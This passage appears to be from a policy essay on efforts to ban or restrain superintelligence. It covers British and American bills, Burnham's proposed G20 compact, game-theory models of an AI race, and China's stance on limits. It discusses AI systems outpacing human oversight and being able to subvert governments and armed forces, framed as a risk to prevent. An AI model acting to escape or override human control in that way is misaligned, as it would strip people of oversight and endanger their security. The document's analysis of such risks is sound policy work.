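The next prime minister, Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, went further. On 30 November he brought a letter from the AI Security Institute to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. The institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

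Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
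- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Choosing the G20 as the forum responds to the objection because the United States and China are both members, so a compact there would not bind only the cautious countries. Any government could also want the first guardrail for its own sake, since even a Chinese official who does not trust Britain could prefer AI that does what Chinese officials want.

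But the guardrails are much easier to sign than a ban. None of them prohibits superintelligence, limits compute or slows development. Two governments could accept all four and keep racing, each convinced that its own developers had the technology under control. Checks by independent experts would be the most demanding part, and their effectiveness would depend on who chose the experts and what the developers had to show them.

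Prime Minister Burnham also has to win over Washington. The Associated Press contrasted his warning with Trump's emphasis on winning the race against China. Burnham plans to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

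### Sobel's bill

In December 2025 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that Britain should make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and lead the negotiation of an international prohibition. He reminded his party that its manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the Commons. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill.

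ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Under the bill, a person who deliberately or recklessly develops such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

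Inspectors would have to act before a system could overpower the police, so the draft also regulates what it calls precursors. Suppliers of compute would have to keep records of who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies on its own. The only work the draft would ban completely is research intended to let AI systems carry out AI research largely by themselves.

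The ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, regardless of what other countries had agreed to, so at least for hacking it is the unilateral restraint that Markham opposed. Alfour had wanted international agreements to set the limits on hacking ability, but ControlAI's draft would impose such limits on British developers first. It would also bind government agencies, so Britain could not quietly develop these abilities while it looked for partners.

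Under Part 5 of the draft, the home secretary "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to induce countries outside the agreement to join. Ministers would have to hold or co-host an international meeting at least every six months and report to Parliament annually on their progress. They would also have to prepare plans, involving the armed forces and intelligence services, in case someone abroad came close to building a superintelligence.

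Those duties are unusually specific, but they only require ministers to try. The draft would require ministers to talk to the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The home secretary would choose which other governments to include, and could comply for years without serious talks with China. The domestic ban would continue even if the talks failed.

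The draft also accepts that British law cannot stop the technology. Work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence. A company with laboratories in London, such as Google DeepMind, could move the forbidden research to California, and Britain would lose the jobs without becoming much safer. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Miotti conceded that a national law does not solve the problem of another country building superintelligence. He thought only international agreements could. The domestic ban is therefore worth having mainly if it makes Britain more persuasive abroad, and nobody can know whether it will until Britain tries it.

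Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but left room for narrower measures on national security. Stan reported that the government kept to that position a week later, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban. The Commons listed the bill for a second reading on 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted that such private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

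Sobel had also argued that AI safety must form part of Britain's G20 presidency, and that every delay to international talks increased the danger. By the end of November Burnham had taken up that part of the programme. The AI Security Institute's letter or the year's cyberattacks may have prompted him rather than the bill, but his government was more willing to seek an international agreement than to restrict British developers first.

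### What ControlAI's briefings can show

ControlAI has influenced much of this activity, and most of what is known about its private meetings with legislators comes from ControlAI. Miotti told the Canadian committee that the office of Burnham's predecessor as prime minister had invited the organisation to present a bill that would ban superintelligence. The invitation did not lead to a government bill. In September 2026 Miotti said ControlAI had shared a draft with congressional offices from both American parties.

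The growing list of British supporters is public and easier to assess. By the autumn of 2026, according to Sobel, more than 125 parliamentarians had recognised superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A legislator can hold both positions and still refuse to ban anything until China does. The letter asking Burnham to back Sobel's bill was a stricter test, and it attracted a little over 70 names in a Parliament of 650 MPs and several hundred peers. Some supporters may not have seen the letter in time, so the difference between the two numbers should not carry much weight.

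Neither number shows how many legislators heard a briefing and were unconvinced, or what they asked about China. A public record of those questions would be more useful than a longer list of names. A backbencher also risks little by signing a statement, but could risk a good deal by voting against the government's wishes on a bill that might drive away investment.

The briefings also make it harder to treat the speeches as independent evidence. Hunt and Foster both thanked ControlAI in the January debate, and both noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive was willing to support a pause if everyone else did. Clement-Jones used the same 3 per cent figure about Anthropic that Thériault had used in Ottawa three days before. The speakers may have found this material separately, since all of it was public. Still, the use of the same examples in two parliaments in one week is better evidence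 of an effective campaign than of two parliaments independently reaching the same conclusion.

### The Sanders–Casar proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a US bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill had been introduced, but Mynet reported the following week that Sanders's office expected to introduce it in the coming weeks.

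*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, uses a much broader definition than Sobel's. It includes any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This could arguably cover systems that companies already sell. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

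The proposal would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level federal agency had written its rules and begun reviewing models. This makes it far more vulnerable to the rival-state objection than Sobel's bill, because the United States leads in AI, whereas Britain could stop without changing which country is ahead. Setting up the agency and writing its rules could easily take more than a year, and by ChinaTalk's estimates China could catch up in seven to nine months.

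Sanders and Casar's proposal would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. Export controls might slow China during the pause. But neither the ban nor the pause would depend on a Chinese commitment, so American negotiators could no longer offer to stop in exchange for one.

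In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti asked "And what about China?" and answered that superintelligence built in any country would threaten every other. He therefore argued that an American ban should come with a policy, shared with allies, to prevent and deter the development of superintelligence elsewhere, starting with bilateral agreements. The draft ControlAI had shown to congressional offices would prohibit only superintelligence and let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness. A pause on all advanced AI would sacrifice some of both, so the narrower ban should be easier to defend to a member who worries about China. But it needs a clear line between superintelligence and other AI, which the broader pause could do without for a time.

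Mynet expected both the British and American bills to fail. It thought the American bill would fail because Republicans controlled Congress and the ban contradicted the White House's plans. The Democrats' victory in the November elections meant that Republicans would no longer control Congress from January 2027, but a ban would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

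## Whether racing is the rational choice

The pause that Sanders and Casar want would bind American companies whatever China did, while Baroness Foster's moratorium would begin only with verifiable commitments from every major AI nation. A self-interested country's best choice between these and racing depends on what it would gain and lose in each case and on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work this out. It shows how much the probability of a catastrophe and the intentions of the Chinese government each matter to the choice, but it cannot determine what they are.

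People who raise the rival-state objection usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure in the argument that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side still has reason to race even if its rival has stopped, because the rival is then easier to beat.

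In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if it trusts the other to stop, and otherwise prefers to race. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that the political scientist Robert Jervis retells in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who work together will trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would rather have the stag, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay.

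### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build superintelligence or stop. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If there is no catastrophe, a state that builds alone gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first and so expects 5. If both stop, each gets 6, because they keep the benefits of ordinary AI and spend nothing on the race. A catastrophe gives everyone −100, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if one state builds and p′ if both race.

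A state that builds alone therefore expects 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. The state that stopped expects −100p, since it shares the catastrophe but not the prize. If both states race, each expects 5(1 − p′) − 100p′, or 5 − 105p′.

| What the states do | Expected payoff to this state | p = p′ = 1% | p = p′ = 10% | p = 10%, p′ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It builds, the rival stops | 10 − 110p | 8.9 | −1 | −1 |
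| It stops, the rival builds | −100p | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Both race | 5 − 105p′ | 3.95 | −5.5 | −16 |

When both risks are 1 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets 8.9 instead of 6 if its rival stops, and 3.95 instead of −1 if its rival races. Both states would still prefer a treaty (6 each) to a race (3.95 each). But each would gain 2.9 by cheating, so the treaty would need a penalty larger than that and a good chance of catching the cheat. Building alone stops being better than mutual restraint once p passes 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent, because 10 − 110p then falls below 6.

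At 10 per cent the game is an assurance game, in which each state does best by matching its rival. If the rival stops, stopping gives 6 and racing gives −1. If the rival races, stopping gives −10 and racing gives −5.5. A state that thinks its rival will stop with probability q therefore expects 6q − 10(1 − q) from stopping and −q − 5.5(1 − q) from racing, so stopping is better when q is above about 39 per cent. On these payoffs, a government can think its rival will probably race and still do better by stopping.

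Now suppose that p stays at 10 per cent for a single project but the risk of catastrophe rises to p′ when both states race. Against a racing rival, stopping gives −10 and joining in gives 5 − 105p′, so joining is worse once p′ exceeds 15/105, or about 14 per cent. Stopping is then best whatever the rival does, a situation game theorists call harmony. If the rival races, the state that stops still faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but it would be worse off if it raced too.

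A high risk of catastrophe is not enough to produce Harmony. If p and p′ are equal, a state with a racing rival always does a little better by racing, unless catastrophe is certain, because the danger is the same either way and racing gives it a chance at the prize. Leahy's claim that nobody wins if anyone builds superintelligence is therefore a good reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't by itself give a country a reason to stop alone. A country would have that reason only if a second project or the haste of a race made catastrophe several percentage points more likely.

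The race could also be a game of chicken. If a single project carries a 1 per cent risk and a race carries 10 per cent, each state would most like to build alone, but would rather stop than join a rival who is already building. Each side then gains by convincing the other that it will never give way. Jervis lists some of the usual tactics, such as making binding commitments or pretending not to understand the situation. A leader who announces that nothing will slow his country down could be playing chicken, and his rival would find it hard to tell this from real disbelief in the danger.

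### How bad it would be to lose

A payoff of 0 implies that losing is fairly harmless, but many legislators think losing would be much worse, so the table below gives the loser a negative payoff. With two racers, each expects the average of that payoff and 10. The risk from a single project is 10 per cent throughout.

| Payoff for losing to the rival | Trust needed before stopping is better, if p′ is also 10% | Value of p′ above which stopping is best even against a racing rival |
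|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 14% |
| −20 | 66% | 24% |
| −50 | 79% | 44% |
| −100 | 88% | none |

In the last row, losing is as bad as the catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about this attitude, which the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed. Officials who share it might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In the example, they would be right to race unless they were at least 88 per cent sure that the rival would hold back.

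But fear of losing never turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is keeping an agreement, a state compares a payoff of 6 for keeping it too with 10 − 110p for breaking it, and neither depends on the payoff for losing. The claim that Chinese supremacy would be a disaster is therefore a strong reason to want proof that China has stopped, but not a reason to race if it has.

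A bigger prize does change the game. If a lone builder got 20, its expected payoff would be 8 at a 10 per cent risk, and it would race even against a rival that had stopped. The risk at which it should hold back rises from 3.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, and with a prize of 50 it rises to 29 per cent. Torres, who expected the winner to become the superpower of the century, could therefore accept the danger and still want to beat a China that had stopped racing. But if extinction counts as −1,000 instead of −100, a state with a prize of 10 should hold back at a risk of only 0.4 per cent. Nobody can measure these values, and two honest people could easily choose numbers that lead to different games.

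### When the security dilemma eases

Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond, instead of having to choose at the same moment.

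His example was the American hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a while. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The current argument over the American lead in AI is similar. A country is near the top of the table above if it could fall some months behind and recover, and near the bottom if a rival could use those months to gain permanent control.

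According to Jervis, cooperation also becomes more likely when mutual restraint brings larger gains, an arms race does more harm, and taking advantage of the other side brings smaller gains. A state can try to change these conditions for its rival as well as for itself, for example by offering the rival a share of the benefits of an agreement or making it less vulnerable to being cheated.

Jervis argued in the second half of his article that the dilemma is also weaker when defence has the advantage over attack and when other states can recognise a state's arms as defensive. Superintelligence seems to meet neither condition. The same project could work on medicines or on ways to destroy another country's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect very advanced AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks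 countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that came second would keep its deterrent, and losing the race would do it less harm than many legislators assume.

Jervis also noticed how easily planners leave out mutual restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned that neither might build. A legislator who asks only what happens if his own country stops and China continues makes the same omission.

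States sometimes have good reason not to trust each other. Even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. Jervis pointed out that British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War how fear can cause conflict, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. If China's leaders wanted superintelligence to dominate others, reassurance would only help them get it.

### How a race could make AI more dangerous

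Harmony depends on p′ being higher than p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, gives one explanation of why it might be. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so teams can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

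If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', their choices lead to a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and e is enmity, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50 per cent risk and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity is halved, two teams run no risk. A team with no competitors would take every precaution, so all the danger in this model comes from competition.

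More surprisingly, information increases the risk. If µ is 2 and two teams have full enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk when neither team knows anything about capabilities, 33 per cent when each knows its own, and 42 per cent when each knows both. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Countries in an assurance game need evidence that a rival isn't racing, but an inspector looking for that evidence might well also discover how close the rival is, which may make countries already in a race less careful.

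The model cannot show whether states would agree to stop, because its teams never have that option. It also treats disaster as no worse than losing to the most hated rival, so its teams take risks that a government afraid of extinction would refuse. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar simplification. In its basic game, one of two countries always builds AI that can replace human thinking in most work, and the countries choose only whether to hurry. The countries are more likely to hurry when coming first is worth more than the risks they perceive. When the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still hurry.

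### Whether the prize brings the danger with it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prize and the danger rise together, whereas the worked example treats them as separate numbers. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first. AI would have to improve very suddenly to give one state such an advantage, because other states could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Sudden improvement would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of.

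They describe two more dangers of trying to win. A rival who understood what was coming might attack the project before it was finished. And the few people in charge of a successful project would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. This second danger counts against Clark's argument that a democracy should win, because the winning country might not remain a democracy.

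Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, two that both race get 1 each, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But setting the payoff for winning alone at 2 assumes most of what they need to prove. They argue that any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both states prefer restraint. Such a chance might make both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that neither state would race while the other held back, they need the danger to exceed some threshold. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, though the risks of war and domestic tyranny make a threshold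 easier to reach.

They also describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It should build, because 10 per cent is less than 20. However, a treaty would change the second figure. If an agreement that Washington trusted brought it below 10 per cent, the same calculation would favour stopping.

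### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state preferred to pause. They measure its cost, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused has none. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

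C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. The symbol σ stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A high σ means that cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances. A second formula covers a rival that races:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For two equally capable states, L is one half and the formulas give these thresholds:

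| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

The thresholds are low for anyone who thinks catastrophe means extinction. They also differ for unequal states. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, and other conditions are as in the top row, the leader would always match a pause by the follower, but the follower would match a pause by the leader only if C were above 3.6. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. In this model, a larger lead makes it easier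 for America to slow down but harder to persuade China to do so, which is awkward for Amodei's plan because he wants a large American lead and, eventually, Chinese cooperation.

In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and any it builds is perfectly safe. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning. Such a pause is closer to a slow race with every precaution than to the prohibition most of the witnesses wanted, and it depends on the unproven assumption that precautions can remove all the danger.

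Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of superintelligence is growing, so a moratorium may be closer than people think. They cite open letters, polls, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the new safety institutes. This is better evidence of the views of researchers and the Western public than of the views of the people who would sign a treaty. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and little of the evidence concerns China's leaders. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

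### The risk of war

The worked example already includes the risk of being overtaken, because it gives two racers even chances of finishing first, but it leaves out war. War would raise p′, and also p if a rival attacked a lone project. Katzke and Futerman think racing carries a serious risk of war unless a state's rivals fail to grasp the stakes, don't know about the project or expect to win themselves.

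Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking the other over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The risk of war therefore depends partly on what the rival believes, since a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to bomb data centres to prevent it.

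Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation, but they also want countries to do safety research on their own and share the results. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet accident. Sharing safety research is sensible in all the games above, since it lowers the danger for everyone. But if research cut both risks in the worked example from 10 per cent to 3, a lone builder would expect 6.7, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Each state would then expect 1.85 from racing, which is far better than a race at the old level of risk but worse than the agreement they might otherwise have reached.

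### Playing more than once

States that meet repeatedly can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later. In the case with a 1 per cent risk, if each state refrains from racing until the other cheats and then races for ever, cheating brings 8.9 once and 3.95 in every later round, while keeping the agreement brings 6 in every round. Keeping it is better if each round is at least 59 per cent likely to lead to another. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) examines how states can lengthen this "shadow of the future" and stresses that they must be able to tell cooperation from defection.

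Repeated play is a poor model for superintelligence, because a decisive victory or a catastrophe would end the game. Repetition can help only with earlier steps, such as limits on each new generation of AI, and only if a state discovers cheating in time to respond. Jervis recommended breaking large bargains into small ones because a state that loses little from each breach can keep testing its rival.

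Repeated risks also add up. If ten successive generations of AI each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent. A government could find racing worthwhile at every step and still wish that both sides had stopped at the start. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to include accumulating risks and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

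### Companies and factions

Many people with different interests shape a country's decisions. A president may care most about the next election, and a company's investors may want a return before a competitor gets one. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politics can lead a country to act against its long-term interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide these decisions and can always speed up development by moving resources away from safety. That may accurately describe a wartime programme, but the US government has not controlled OpenAI or Anthropic in this way.

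The people who decide whether to race may also gain more from racing than their country does. If a small group would control a superintelligence, its members might value winning at 50 when the rest of the country would value it at 10 or less. A company that sells AI to the government also benefits when officials believe that a rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the American lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. Legislators therefore have good reason to get their evidence about China from people who don't profit from the answer, although the lobbying doesn't show that the threat is false.

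Trust is also harder with more than two players. If a state has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is only 41 per cent. In the assurance game above, that is barely high enough to justify the state stopping, even when losing does it no harm.

### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Now suppose the two governments disagree about the danger, and one thinks both risks are 10 per cent while the other thinks they are 1 per cent. The second government will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, because it expects −5.5 from racing and −10 from stopping. One government that doubts the danger is therefore enough to cause a race that the other wants to avoid, unless the worried government thinks a race would be much more dangerous than a single project. In that case it stops and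 leaves the sceptic to build alone.

Governments may also trust their own scientists more than a rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own project would carry a 5 per cent risk, its rival's 20 per cent, and a race between them 12.5 per cent. It would still prefer mutual restraint, with a payoff of 6, to building alone, with a payoff of 4.5. But before it would stop, it would have to be 89 per cent sure that the rival would too. This is a precise version of the position Krishnamoorthi and Clark took in Washington, that a technology's danger is all the more reason to build it first. If both governments think this way, neither will stop unless it is nearly certain that the other will.

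Each government also has to guess what the other believes. If Washington thought there was an even chance that Beijing took the danger seriously, and that a worried Beijing would stop four times out of five, it would put the chance of Beijing stopping at 40 per cent. That is just enough for Washington to stop in the original example, but if losing to China has a payoff of −20, Washington would need the chance to be 66 per cent.

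## What is known of China's willingness to accept limits

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether that chance is nearer 40 per cent or 66. China has never agreed to ban superintelligence, but no American president is known to have asked it to. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who wanted to get rid of advanced AI chips, said in Washington in April 2026 that nobody could convince him the US government had gone to China, explained that AI could kill everyone within years, and proposed stopping it together. The two governments have since discussed incident warnings, model testing and military uses of AI, but they have not announced any talks about a halt. The claim that China would never agree is therefore a forecast that has to rely on indirect evidence.

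### The Sanders panel

Krueger was speaking at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April. Two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China, where it was already 30 April. The livestreamed discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The speakers were Sanders's guests at a public meeting, not witnesses at a committee hearing, and gave no sworn testimony. The newsletter Pekingnology published its own transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

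Xue, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng is a member of that committee and runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Zeng came closer to endorsing a ban. When Sanders asked whether warnings of human extinction were exaggerated, Zeng brought up the Statement on Superintelligence, which he described as a joint position of his, Xue's and Max Tegmark's. He said they wanted to stop superintelligence because nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping it safe enough. He also thought perfectly safe AI might be impossible, and cited the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematical proof. Their results rule out a method that settles every case, but leave open the possibility of proving that a particular system is safe.

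He told Sanders that he was not against powerful AI and hoped a scientific breakthrough would one day produce a "super altruistic" superintelligence that lived alongside people. That hope is compatible with the Statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, but it would complicate a treaty. If nobody can prove that a system is safe, someone has to judge when it is safe enough, and Beijing and Washington could easily reach that judgement at different times.

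Xue was more cautious and did not mention a ban. He called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative," saying that companies all over the world are competing to build models that are safe, reliable and useful. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said. He wanted the two countries to look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap, such as safety standards and technical protocols, and to help poorer countries get access to AI. A government could do all of this without slowing its AI development.

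The invitations annoyed people in Washington. Fox News pointed out that a Chinese ministry backs the expert committee and that the Communist Party funds Tsinghua. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

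The critics were right that Xue and Zeng are not independent of their government, but those ties make Zeng's remarks more informative. A member of an official Chinese committee has more to lose than an ordinary academic by publicly telling an American senator something that Beijing finds unacceptable. His remarks suggest that Chinese officials tolerate the idea of stopping superintelligence, but they don't show that anyone with the power to stop it agrees with him. Governments often ignore their scientific advisers, and neither man claimed to be delivering a message from Beijing.

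Two weeks before the panel, on 14 April 2026, British MPs took evidence from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who knew Zeng's work first-hand from serving with him on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. She appeared with Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Sarah Edwards, opens by describing the frontier AI race as "essentially the global competition to build and control the most advanced AI systems." The inquiry was about business and the future of work, so it was not set up to establish what limits Beijing would agree to. Hall's experience also better equips her to describe Chinese researchers' views than the Politburo's intentions.

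### China's proposals and its rules at home

In October 2023 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to always remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

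Neither proposal would limit what anyone may build. The equal right to develop AI is mainly an argument against American export controls, and China would gain from winning it whatever its leaders thought about superintelligence. Still, a negotiator could use the language about human control. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a government that wants AI to stay under human control at all times has already accepted the main reason for not building one.

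The Chinese word *anquan* makes these statements harder to interpret, because it means both "safety" and "security." William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University pointed this out to American senators in 2023. An official who supports AI *anquan* may be worried about losing control of a machine, or about chatbots that criticise the Party.

China's domestic rules are better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than its proposals are, because the rules place burdens on Chinese companies. Xue told Sanders that China had built a system of several layers, including laws on personal data and cybersecurity, temporary measures on generative AI, and voluntary commitments that a group of companies signed in Shanghai. Zeng described new rules from ten ministries on AI that imitates people. These rules restrict how close a relationship a chatbot may form with a child. The South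 China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents as the rules were about to take effect.

However, these rules mostly concern the AI output that reaches the Chinese public. The measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to people in China and exempt systems that a developer keeps in-house. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a superintelligence without breaking them, just as a Californian one could under the release rules that Tegmark proposed to Canada. Xue also said that regulators try to avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest, and that the system had supported China's progress in AI.

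China's chatbot rules are good evidence that Beijing could make its companies obey a treaty, which some governments would struggle to do. They are weaker evidence that it would agree to one, because a state that censors the internet has reasons to control chatbots other than the risk of extinction, and restricting them doesn't reduce its military power.

### The dialogue with Washington

By the autumn of 2026 the Chinese and US governments were discussing AI directly. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, had not led to regular talks. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism they use for trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week, and both sides then announced a continuing dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's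 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology.

| | White House account | Chinese government account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
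| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

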